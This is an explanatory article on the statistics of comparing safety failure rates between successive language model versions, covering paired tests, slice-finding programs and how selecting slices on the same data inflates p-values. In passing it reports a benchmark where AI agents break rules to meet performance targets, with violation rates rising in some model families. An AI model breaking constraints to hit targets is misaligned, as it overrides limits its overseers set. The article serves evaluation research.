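# Choosing failure slices and testing them on the same data: when p-values for safety differences between model versions are valid

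## What is compared when a model is updated, and what does a p-value say?

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, often replace their models, and an update can change how a model handles dangerous requests. To check for this, evaluators run a version comparison, in which they give an older and a newer model a set of test prompts and count how often each responds unsafely. An overall count can hide a change that affects only some kinds of prompt, so evaluators also look for slices on which the newer model got worse. A slice is a subset of prompts that share a property, such as a topic or a language. Statisticians call it double dipping when an evaluator finds such a slice and then tests it for statistical significance on the same results. Double dipping can make a difference that arose by chance look well established. Researchers in genomics,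 who compare groups of cells on thousands of genes at once, face the same problem and have developed tests meant to avoid it.

Updates make some models safer and others less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents in 40 simulated work scenarios where breaking a rule helps to meet a performance target. It compares current models with their predecessors and finds that the rate of serious violations rose in four model families and fell in five, going by the measured rates alone. An average can also combine changes in opposite directions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT models succeeded 8% more often overall in the later of two test phases, with an 18% rise for prompts that included images and a 4% fall for text-only prompts.

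### From a response to a failure rate

A language model draws its response at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistical literature on evaluation, lists hardware and the test environment as further sources of variation and states that evaluation pipelines often ignore all of them.

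Most evaluators use a judge, usually another language model with written instructions, to score each response rather than reading thousands by hand. The failure rate is the share of responses that the judge scores as unsafe. Li and colleagues, for example, used four judge models, took the median of their severity scores on a scale from 0 to 5, and counted a run as misaligned if the median was 3 or above.

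The judge may affect a comparison less than one would fear. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had a judge model score 600 replies a second time and got the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the tested models. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel when it scores both versions the same way, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. However, a judge may not score both versions the same way if an update changes the style of the model's answers, because its scores may depend on style. The choice of judge can also matter a great deal. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of successive versions of Google's open Gemma models, two judges agreed 96.2% of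 the time on whether a response was a refusal. On whether it was harmful, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A significance test takes the scores as given, so its result concerns failures as one particular judge defines them.

### The running example

One invented comparison serves as the example throughout. Two versions of a model, Old and New, each answer the same 2,000 prompts once. An evaluator made the prompts by filling in the blanks in 100 templates, with 20 prompts per template. The prompts have 40 different tags, such as "cybercrime", "medical", "Spanish" or "role-play", and a prompt can have more than one. The judge scores each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For prompt i, the score difference d_i is New's score minus Old's. It equals 1 if only New failed, −1 if only Old failed, and 0 if the two scores match.

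Suppose the results come out like this:

| | New safe | New unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old safe** | 1,810 | 70 |
| **Old unsafe** | 40 | 80 |

Old failed on 120 prompts, or 6.0%, and New on 150, or 7.5%. The difference is 1.5 percentage points. Had the evaluator drawn other prompts, or sampled the responses again, it would have come out somewhat differently, and the standard error measures by how much: it is the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same n questions:

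SE = √( Var(d) / n )

Here Var(d), the variance of the 2,000 score differences, is 0.0548, and the standard error is 0.52 points. (This calculation treats the prompts as unrelated, which is doubtful when 20 of them share a template.) The measured difference is 2.87 standard errors from zero.

### Reading the p-value

A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that New and Old fail equally often. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if that hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. With 2,000 prompts, the average difference closely follows a bell curve, so the observed difference, 2.87 standard errors from zero, has a p-value of about 0.004, counting differences in either direction. An evaluator who cares only about whether New got worse can run a one-sided test, which counts only differences in that direction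 and here halves the p-value, but must choose it before seeing the results.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of these quantities. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability of that hypothesis. The most tempting misreading is that a p-value of 0.004 leaves a 0.4% chance that the null hypothesis is true. A small set of prompts can also produce a large p-value even when the change is serious, so a large p-value does not show that nothing changed.

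Greenland and colleagues also stress how much the phrase "every other assumption" covers. It includes random sampling of the data and the assumption that no analyst used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A p-value can be tiny because New is worse or because someone looked at many differences and reported the largest, and readers can't tell which from the p-value alone.

Evaluators usually fix a cut-off in advance, by convention 0.05, and report a difference when the p-value is at or below it. The type I error rate is how often this procedure reports a difference when the null hypothesis is true. In a valid test with a cut-off of 0.05, it is at most 5%. Kaplan checked this by having 40 model configurations answer a set of safety questions twice, so that the true difference was zero in every case. The two runs still differed by about 3 points in a typical case. The 95%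 confidence interval, the range of differences that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject, excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the expected 5%. A reported change of 3 points without a standard error may therefore reflect only variation between runs.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. It depends on the size of the difference, so evaluators often calculate the smallest difference they would detect 80% of the time. With a two-sided cut-off of 0.05, that difference is 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach the cut-off plus 0.84 so that the result falls short of it only 20% of the time. In the running example, this is about 1.5 points. In Miller's example, where the score differences have a variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions.

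Published comparisons often involve much smaller changes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro of +0.10% in automated text safety, +0.11% in multilingual safety and −0.33% in image-to-text safety, without standard errors or prompt counts. In the running example, Old and New get different scores on 5.5% of the prompts. At that rate, detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points four times out of five would take roughly 430,000 independent prompts, or fewer if the versions disagreed less often. Google DeepMind writes that it expects variation in these results. It also reports that staff reviewed the flagged content by hand, which is probably more informative than the second decimal place of these changes, and found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

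### Same prompts or different prompts

The running example has a paired design, in which both versions, Old and New, answer the same prompts. The analysis uses a single sample of 2,000 differences between them to test whether the mean difference is zero. Statisticians call this a one-sample test, even though it compares two models.

An evaluator could also treat the failure rates of 6.0% and 7.5% as coming from unrelated sets of prompts. The standard error of the difference would then be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 0.79 points, and the p-value would be about 0.06. A paired analysis of the same 4,000 responses gives a p-value of 0.004.

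The gap arises because some prompts are hard for both versions. An unlucky draw with many hard prompts raises both failure rates together and leaves the difference between them largely alone. Miller puts this in a formula. He writes the score on a question as the model's average score on that question, x, plus a random part that changes from one response to the next. The random parts of two models are independent, so only the averages can move together, and

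paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 Cov(x_Old, x_New) / n

The covariance is positive when the two versions tend to find the same prompts hard. If both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5, pairing removes half of the variance. (Miller prints a third because of an arithmetic slip; the formula reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9.) Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular evaluations. In the running example the correlation is 0.57. Scores from two versions of one model should correlate at least as strongly as scores from two competing models, although most of this evidence comes from tests of correctness, and an update that overhauled the safety training could weaken the correlation. If the covariance were negative, with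 New failing mostly where Old had been safe and vice versa, pairing would make the standard error larger, but it would still be the right one to report. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, showed that Miller's formula is the two-model case of a more general model that handles any number of versions.

A true two-sample design uses different prompts for each version, as when a company scores a sample of real conversations from the month before a release and another from the month after. Variation between prompts doesn't cancel, so the unpaired standard error applies. Users may also ask about different things in the second month. If medical questions become more common and both versions often fail on them, New's failure rate will be higher even if it handles each question exactly as the previous version did. This cannot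 happen in the paired design, because both versions answer every prompt.

### These prompts or new ones

A difference of 1.5 points can support a claim about these 2,000 prompts or about new prompts of the same kind, and the standard error is different for each claim.

For a claim about the fixed prompts, the target is the average difference in failure rate that the evaluator would find by running the same 2,000 prompts repeatedly. Only the sampling of responses is random. For a claim about new prompts, the choice of prompts is random as well. Miller takes this second view and treats an evaluation's questions as draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The target is then the average over that population.

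*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in an evaluation into prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the responses, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions, but the order could easily reverse on another 100 of the same kind, since each score would typically shift by about 5. Collecting more responses per prompt reduces only the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of a typical difference between two models at 6% unpaired, 4% paired, and 1 to 2% when the comparison is paired and averaged over many responses to each problem.

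In a safety example from the benchmark of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violation in 80 runs, two for each of the 40 scenarios, at a setting that keeps randomness in the responses low. The failure rate for those scenarios is very close to zero, but the 95% upper bound on the rate for the wider population of such scenarios is 8.81%. Li and colleagues say that their claims hold for the kind of scenario they tested and do not estimate how often incidents occur in deployment.

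*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also warns that the usual standard error, computed from the spread of scores across questions, is too large for the fixed-prompt target. In the running example, the standard error of 0.52 points includes variation between prompts, and with only one response to each prompt the evaluator cannot tell how much. If repeated sampling showed that half of the variance came from the responses, the standard error for these 2,000 prompts would be 0.37 points. When an update has changed nothing on any prompt, the prompts add no variance to the differences and the two standard errors are equal. They differ when New is better on some prompts and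 worse on others, which is when an evaluator would want to look at slices.

Most safety questions concern new prompts, because users will not type the ones in the test set. The fixed-prompt claim is appropriate when the test prompts themselves matter, such as a list of specific attacks that a developer has promised to block. The new-prompt claim requires the test prompts to be something like a random draw from the population of interest, which cannot be checked with the formula.

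### A slice as a projection

So far the comparison has produced one number, but with the tags we can compute 40, one for each tag. We represent the tags of prompt i as a vector g_i with 40 entries, 1 for each tag the prompt carries and 0 elsewhere, and multiply it by the score difference d_i. If New alone failed on a prompt tagged only "Spanish" and "cybercrime", the product has a 1 in those two entries and 0 in the other 38. If Old alone failed, those two entries are −1. If the scores match, all 40 entries are 0.

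The average of these vectors over the 2,000 prompts estimates μ, their mean over the population of prompts. Each coordinate of μ belongs to one tag and equals the share of prompts with that tag times the difference in failure rate among them. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 prompts carry the tag "medical", and that New alone failed on 9 of these and Old alone failed on 2. The difference within the slice is 7 points, and the medical coordinate of the average is 7/2,000, or 0.35 points. For a tag that occurs at all, the coordinate of μ is zero exactly when the two versions fail equally often on that slice. Testing the coordinate is therefore nearly the same as testing the slice difference. In this example, the slice difference is 2.16 standard errors from zero and the coordinate is 2.11. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the slice difference is 3.2 points, so a change would have to be about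 9 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Choosing a slice means choosing one coordinate of μ, which is the simplest kind of projection. A projection uses a direction u, a list of 40 weights, to reduce μ to the single number u′μ, the sum of the coordinates multiplied by their weights. A weight of 1 on "medical" and 0 on everything else gives the medical slice. The Gemma study found that the loss of safety in Gemma 3 was concentrated in cybercrime and misinformation. A direction with equal weights on those two tags would capture that loss, with any prompt that carried both tags counting twice. Weights of opposite sign show whether one slice got worse by more than another. No set of weights on the separate tags isolates prompts that are both Spanish and medical, so an evaluator who cares about that combination has to add a tag for it.

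Statisticians have studied the problem in this form. Zhang, Lei and Roeder (2024), in *Adaptive Projected Two-Sample Comparisons for Single-Cell Gene Expression Data*, compare case samples with controls, with genes in place of tags. Because their design has two samples, they work with the difference between two mean vectors. In the paired design, μ is already a mean of differences and plays the same role.

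The global null is that μ is zero in all 40 coordinates, meaning that New and Old fail equally often on every tag. The projected null for a direction u is that u′μ is zero, and μ can be nonzero in other directions.

If the global null is true, so is every projected null, but a projected null can be true when the global null is false. For example, if u gives equal weights to an "image" tag and a "text only" tag, New could be worse on one and better on the other by amounts that cancel in the weighted sum. Rejecting a projected null is therefore more informative than rejecting the global null. As Zhang and colleagues point out, when u has only a few non-zero weights, the rejection locates a difference in at least one of those features. Even if the global null is true, New may still have changed. It could have become worse on polite requests and better on rude ones, and μ may stay at zero if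 no tag records politeness.

When the direction u is known beforehand, the evaluator can test the projected null with existing methods. The evaluator computes d_i times u′g_i for each prompt, averages the results and divides the average by its standard error. For the medical tag, this gives a p-value of about 0.03. That is a fair but rough approximation if the evaluator chose medical prompts before seeing any scores, because the whole difference comes from only 11 prompts. If the evaluator instead chose "medical" because it had the widest gap of all 40 tags, then u depends on the scores, and the assumption that Greenland and colleagues insist on is false.

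## How are failure slices found and reported?

An evaluator with 40 tags can find the "medical" slice by sorting a spreadsheet. But 40 tags also form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, such as medical role-play prompts in Spanish, and some failures follow a pattern that no tag records. Machine learning researchers have written programs to search for such slices. Most look for inputs on which a single classifier (a model that assigns each input a label) has a high loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is). Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that the same search can compare two models if the loss is defined as the second model's loss minus the first's. In the running example, this difference is d_i, New's score minus Old's.

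### Searching combinations of tags

Slice Finder, a program by Chung and colleagues, searches validation data, which developers keep out of training and use to check the model. It begins with slices defined by one condition, such as "country = Germany", and adds conditions one at a time. A slice's average loss must exceed the average in the rest of the data by a minimum effect size, measured in standard deviations. That minimum was 0.4 in several of the experiments. The difference must also be significant in Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. The program lists the slices that meet both requirements and keeps dividing the others until it has as many slices as the user asked for.

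Slice Finder would test whether New worsened more on medical prompts than on other prompts. The running example's test of the medical tag has a different null hypothesis, that the two versions fail equally often on medical prompts. New's failure rate is 7 points above Old's on the 100 medical prompts and 1.2 points above it on the other 1,900. The 5.8-point difference between these increases has a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, but the effect size is only 0.21, so Slice Finder would drop the slice if the minimum effect size were 0.4. If New had worsened by the same amount in every slice, Slice Finder should report nothing.

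Testing many slices leads to false alarms. Chung and colleagues give the example of eight tests at the 0.05 level, which have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing is wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, but the number of tests Slice Finder will run isn't known in advance. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. The program might start with a budget of 0.05 and risk part of it on each test. It loses that part if the slice is not significant, and the budget grows if it is. If the p-values are valid, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries stays at or below 0.05. Slice Finder risks its whole budget on every test, so one early non-significant result can leave nothing for later tests. It therefore tests the simplest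 and largest slices first, since these are the most likely to be significant.

The p-values are the weak point, because the effect-size threshold and the t-test use the same data. Suppose a slice contains 20 of 2,000 examples and the loss varies equally inside and outside it. An effect size of 0.4 then gives a t-statistic of 1.78 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. Any slice of this size that meets the threshold therefore also passes a 0.05 test, including the 4 or 5 in every 100 slices with no real difference that meet it by chance. The program deducts nothing from its budget for slices that fail the threshold. With 100 examples in the slice, the problem nearly disappears, because an effect size of 0.4 gives a t-statistic of about 3.9, which rarely occurs by chance.

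*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives a worked example of the same weakness with LORD, a related budget method. A t-test on cross-validated results, which reuse the same data across folds, exaggerated the significance by orders of magnitude and produced three discoveries, while a valid test on separate held-out data produced none. The budget was correct in both cases, but it can't fix an invalid p-value.

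Slice Finder at least runs a test and limits the errors from running many. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also tests slices on the dataset it searches, and uses their p-values to rank the candidates in its queue. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, drop the test in favour of a score. For a slice S that contains |S| of n examples, it is

score = w × (average error in S / average error overall − 1) − (1 − w) × (n / |S| − 1)

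The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The user chooses the weight w. Adding a condition to a slice cannot increase its size or total error, so SliceLine can rule out whole branches of the search without evaluating them. Unlike Slice Finder, it is guaranteed to find the slices with the highest scores.

Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the program returns only a few slices, each slice has to be fairly large, and a person inspects the results with the help of statistical tests. The default minimum size is 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. Their argument is not very reassuring, because choosing the top few slices out of thousands favors those that scored high by chance. With New's failure rate of 7.5% and w set to 0.95, a slice of 100 prompts has a positive score if New fails on more than 15 of them.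 About 3 in every 1,000 slices of that size would do so by chance, and the search covers thousands of combinations, although many of them would contain fewer than 100 prompts.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for text patterns associated with a particular label, which may be shortcuts that a classifier has learned, and tests them on separate data. It splits the data into a discovery set and a validation set. On the discovery set, it tests every pair of pattern and label, corrects for the number of tests, and discards pairs whose association is weak or whose pattern is rare. It then retests the remaining pairs on the validation set and keeps those that are still significant and strong, so the second p-value comes from data that wasn't used to choose the pattern.

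### Grouping inputs by similarity

Other programs find slices without tags. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding or representation, and similar inputs tend to get similar lists. A slice can then be a group of inputs with similar embeddings where the model often fails.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for such a region directly. Their program places a "spotlight" with centre μ and gives the input with representation x_i the weight max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0), so that inputs near the centre count most and distant ones not at all. It then adjusts the centre μ and the width, which τ controls, to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The total weight has to stay above a minimum, usually 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data, so that the spotlight can't shrink to a few bad cases. To find another region,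 the program reduces the loss of the inputs it has already lit up and searches again.

d'Eon and colleagues searched validation data for spotlights with high loss and judged the results by looking at the images or listing unusually frequent words. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which a classifier trained on English consistently called negative. This finding is convincing because it has an obvious explanation. The high loss inside the spotlight is much weaker evidence, because the search selects for it. A very wide spotlight covers the whole dataset almost evenly, so the best spotlight can hardly have a loss below the overall average, and even when errors are random its loss will usually be well above that average.

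*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the validation data into groups by fitting a mixture model, which assumes that every input belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, mix of correct labels and mix of predictions, so inputs are grouped together if they look alike and the model being tested makes the same kind of mistake on them. For images, the embeddings come from a network trained on pictures with captions, so Domino can also search a list of phrases for the one that best describes each group.

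Eyuboglu and colleagues used a separate test set to measure how often Domino finds slices that are known to exist. They set up 1,235 cases, each with a known slice where a classifier performed badly. They fitted Domino to the validation set, applied the resulting groups to the test set and checked whether the top members of a group belonged to the known slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This detection rate is roughly analogous to statistical power. Every case contained a real slice, so the experiment could not measure the equivalent of a type I error rate, which is how often Domino points to a slice when the errors are scattered at random.

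### Concepts and written hypotheses

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that works only with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the validation inputs that the model got wrong, finds the concepts whose predicted values most influence the label, and groups the errors by their scores on those concepts. To explain a group, it changes one concept at a time and measures which change does most to move an input out of the group.

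CB-SLICE can give specific explanations. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, it found that the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2. However, it groups only the errors, so it shows what they have in common but not how often the model fails. If half of a model's failures are on English prompts, we still need to know how many English prompts it handled safely to calculate their failure rate. Konforti and colleagues encountered this problem in a test on bird photos. Land birds in front of water were a known source of errors, but the model classified about 80% of them correctly. The researchers went back to the full dataset to explain the failures. To choose which groups a person should look at first, CB-SLICE scores them on how consistent the errors are and how similar the inputs are, with a penalty for very small groups. It does not use a significance test for this.

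*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests hypotheses, written in ordinary language, about when programs that locate objects in images fail. A language model uses a description of the task to list conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". Further hypotheses come from captions for a sample of the images, written by a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. That model also scores every object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each hypothesis. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. A second version instead requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05, and correcting for the number of hypotheses changed its results little.

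Hypotheses that a language model writes from the task description alone don't depend on the errors in the data, which removes one source of double dipping. The program introduces another when it selects the steepest of many slopes, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. GH-ESD checks its hypotheses on the same images it searches for slices, and doesn't use a separate set to confirm the ones it keeps.

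GH-ESD also produces a much shorter list than a search over tags. In one comparison it returned 102 slices, while HiBug2, a program that combines tags, returned 3,666. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's slices and 36% of HiBug2's matched a failure that experts had identified. An evaluator who wanted to confirm GH-ESD's slices on new data would therefore have far fewer tests to run. However, both programs would do worse on real evaluation results, which contain many scattered errors that belong to no pattern and can lead a search to false ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed such errors from the benchmark by replacing the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the experts' slices.

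### Tests that look for any change

An evaluator can avoid the search altogether by asking only whether the model has changed. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, designed a test of this kind for developers who use a model over the internet and may not hear about an update. They collect two samples of generated text and compute a feature of each text, such as its word count or how positive it sounds. They compare the samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x, let F₁(x) and F₂(x) be the shares of texts in the two samples whose feature is at most x. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

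D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The test can therefore reject it when the distributions differ in spread or shape, even if their averages are the same.

The researchers first split the output of each of five OpenAI models into two halves, and the test correctly found no difference between the halves for any model. Between different models, the p-values were practically zero. The researchers also replaced some of one model's texts with another's, which made differences harder to detect. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the test detected a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points in the share of the second model's text, but not a difference of 1 point. This is because D has to exceed about 0.013 to be significant at that sample size, and changing 1% of the texts can shift the true distribution by at most 0.01. A safety problem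 that affects one response in a hundred could go undetected for the same reason.

Testing several features again creates a multiple-testing problem, so Dima and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction and report a change if any feature passes the stricter cut-off. They also try Fisher's method, which combines k p-values into −2 Σ ln p and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. This method requires independent p-values. They apply it to word count, sentiment and diversity of vocabulary, which they call "arguably independent", but all three are measured on the same texts, and a longer answer may well differ in the other two.

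Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meaning of responses to a single prompt. Applied to the running example, their method would work as follows:

1. Draw k responses from Old and k from New, and convert each one into an embedding.
2. Compute how similar Old's responses are to one another, and how similar they are to New's.
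3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. Shuffle all 2k responses into two random groups, repeat steps 2 and 3, and do this many times.

The p-value is essentially the share of shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the real one. Under the null hypothesis, Old and New have the same distribution of responses to this prompt, so the labels "Old" and "New" are arbitrary and can be shuffled. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the responses rather than the similarities because similarities that share a response are correlated. In one experiment, they replaced the reference model, GPT-4, with other models. With the number of responses they drew, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly from GPT-4.

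Both tests give valid p-values if the evaluator chooses the feature or similarity measure beforehand, because the hypothesis then doesn't depend on the results. However, the hypothesis is very broad, so an update that makes a model wordier or safer can lead to a rejection. A rejection is useful for detecting an unannounced change, but after a planned release the evaluator already knows that the model has changed and wants to know where it got worse.

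### What published comparisons report

When developers release a model, they usually publish a model card or system card that summarises how they tested it. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card reports changes in broad categories, such as text safety and multilingual safety, which Google DeepMind probably didn't need to search the results to find. The card also omits standard errors, which is a more obvious fault than its choice of categories.

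The studies of successive models are closer to the problem. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* highlights image prompts, a category that anyone might have named in advance. The Gemma study highlights cybercrime and misinformation. Even if its list of topics was fixed beforehand, someone had to look at the results to see that the loss of safety was concentrated in those two. Such exploration is normal and useful. It becomes double dipping only if someone then tests those two topics on the same responses as though they had been chosen in advance. None of this shows that either study double dipped.

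There appears to be no survey of how often safety evaluators double dip. The nearest evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these down to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a set of questions about each paper. They found that 16.0%, or about 71 papers, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". This figure is sometimes cited as the share of AI benchmark papers that use statistical tests, but it also includes papers that used uncertainty estimates.

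The 16% would include any paper that only printed error bars, so the share that ran a test may be lower. The experts' answers also involved some judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 out of 1 across all questions. Only 8.1% of the papers concerned alignment, and the review did not cover the model cards that companies publish outside conferences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, repeats the 16% figure and rightly adds that it does not mean every reported difference is noise.

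We can also learn little about double dipping from the 16% figure, because only papers that run a test can misuse one. In the other 84%, readers who see a striking gap in one category have to guess whether chance could explain it, often without knowing how many categories the researchers examined. Bean and colleagues also found that 17.1% of the papers selected at least some of their test items at random, including 7.0% that used random selection alone. For the rest, it would be hard to define the population of questions that even a correct standard error describes.

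## How far off is the p-value when one dataset does both jobs?

Suppose New is an exact copy of Old. The true difference is then zero in every slice and along every direction, so any significant result is a false alarm. The two sets of scores will still differ on some prompts, because both models draw their responses at random, and an evaluator who searches for the largest difference will find one. The more freely the evaluator can search, the more misleading the p-value for that difference will be.

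### The best of 40 slices

Suppose the evaluator tests each of the 40 tags to see whether New got worse, using a one-sided test with a cut-off of 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the 40 tests as independent and assume that each z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) follows the bell curve. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

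1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

An evaluator who tests only the slice with the largest z-score has the same 87% error rate, because that slice is significant whenever any slice is. Skipping the other 39 tests doesn't help, since the evaluator has already used those slices' z-scores to choose which one to test.

When nothing has changed between the model versions, the largest of the 40 z-scores averages about 2.2, and half the time its p-value is below 0.017. In the running example, the medical slice has a z-score of 2.16, very close to that average. Its one-sided p-value is 0.015 if the evaluator chose medical prompts in advance, but 0.46 if the evaluator chose them because they had the largest z-score among 40 tags.

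Real tags overlap, so their z-scores tend to rise and fall together and the error rate is somewhat below 87%. If all 40 tags marked the same prompts, there would be only one test and the rate would be 5%. The Bonferroni correction is valid however much the tags overlap. It requires a p-value of at most 0.00125, or a z-score of about 3.0, which the medical slice doesn't reach.

The ordinary p-value is wrong because it compares the largest z-score among 40 slices with the distribution for a single slice. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) describes the same fault in genomics, where researchers estimate a hidden property of each cell from its gene data and then test which genes vary with that property. The test statistic uses the data twice, but the distribution behind the p-value accounts only for the second use. Tutorials for two popular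 software packages, Seurat and Monocle3, include variants of this method.

Choosing a slice doesn't invalidate the p-value if the scores play no part in the choice. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) make this point about regression in *Valid post-selection inference*. Analysts often look at the outcome when choosing which variables to include, but if they choose without using it, the usual tests remain valid. An evaluator can likewise pick the slice with the most prompts, or the one that matters most to users, and then run the usual test.

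### A free choice of direction

A program that learns a direction can give every feature its own weight instead of picking just one feature, so it can add up many small chance differences that would otherwise partly cancel.

Suppose 100 uncorrelated features each have a variance of 1 and a z-score of either +1 or −1. None of them is significant on its own. If the learned direction gives each feature a weight of 0.1, with the same sign as its z-score, every feature adds 0.1 to the weighted sum of z-scores, which comes to 10. The squared weights add up to 1, so this sum would have a standard error of 1 if the direction had been fixed in advance. The learned direction therefore appears to be 10 standard errors from zero.

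In general, the best direction weights each feature in proportion to its z-score, and the result is

largest z = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_p²)

where p is the number of features. When the versions don't differ, each squared z-score averages 1, so the sum is about p and the largest z-score is about √p. For 100 features it is nearly always between 8.5 and 11.5. A plug-in test, which treats the direction as if it had been known in advance, would typically give a p-value of around 10⁻²³ for two identical models. Its type I error rate is practically 100%.

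Correlation between the features doesn't lower this figure if the search accounts for it, but features that only duplicate others don't count towards p. Most real searches are also more restricted than this one. If the direction can use only 5 of the 100 features, the best choice has a z-score of about 5, which still gives a p-value below one in a million.

The learned score doesn't have to be a weighted sum. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) trains a "distinguisher" to tell two samples apart, then tests whether it ranks the items of one sample above those of the other. The paper warns that using the same data for both steps compromises the test. A flexible enough distinguisher could memorise which items belong to which sample and appear to separate two samples from the same population almost perfectly.

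### Why a count of slices is not enough

An evaluator with 100 features might apply the Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, which requires a two-sided z-score of about 3.5. This correctly accounts for picking one feature, but a freely learned direction will pass it almost every time. According to Berk and colleagues, the cut-off must grow like √(2 log d) for d uncorrelated tests and like √d for a search over every direction in d dimensions. At d = 100, these are about 3 and 10.

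Counting the directions doesn't work either, because there are infinitely many. Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, connects the finite and the continuous search. Zhang, one of Berk's co-authors, shows that when an analyst tries N directions in d dimensions, the largest z-score is, for large N and d, at most about

√( d × (1 − N^(−2/(d−1))) )

and that directions scattered at random come close to this limit. The table applies the formula to 100 dimensions and sets the result beside the Bonferroni cut-off for the same number of tests.

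| Directions tried | Largest z-score expected by chance, at most | Bonferroni cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 1 trillion | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| All of them | 10 | infinite |

As the search becomes finer, many of the directions are nearly the same, so trying another adds very little. The largest z-score levels off at √d, while the Bonferroni cut-off keeps rising until no result could pass it. An evaluator must therefore choose between a count of directions that is far too small and one that makes the test useless. The cut-off has to be based on d, the dimension of the search, instead. For 100 features, a 5% error rate over all directions requires a cut-off of about 11.2. Such corrections for the whole search also have drawbacks.

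### The difference is exaggerated too

The search also inflates the size of the change. If Old and New were identical and every slice had the medical slice's standard error of 3.2 points, the largest increase in failure rate from Old to New among the 40 slices would still average about 7 points. The increase measured in the medical slice is also 7 points.

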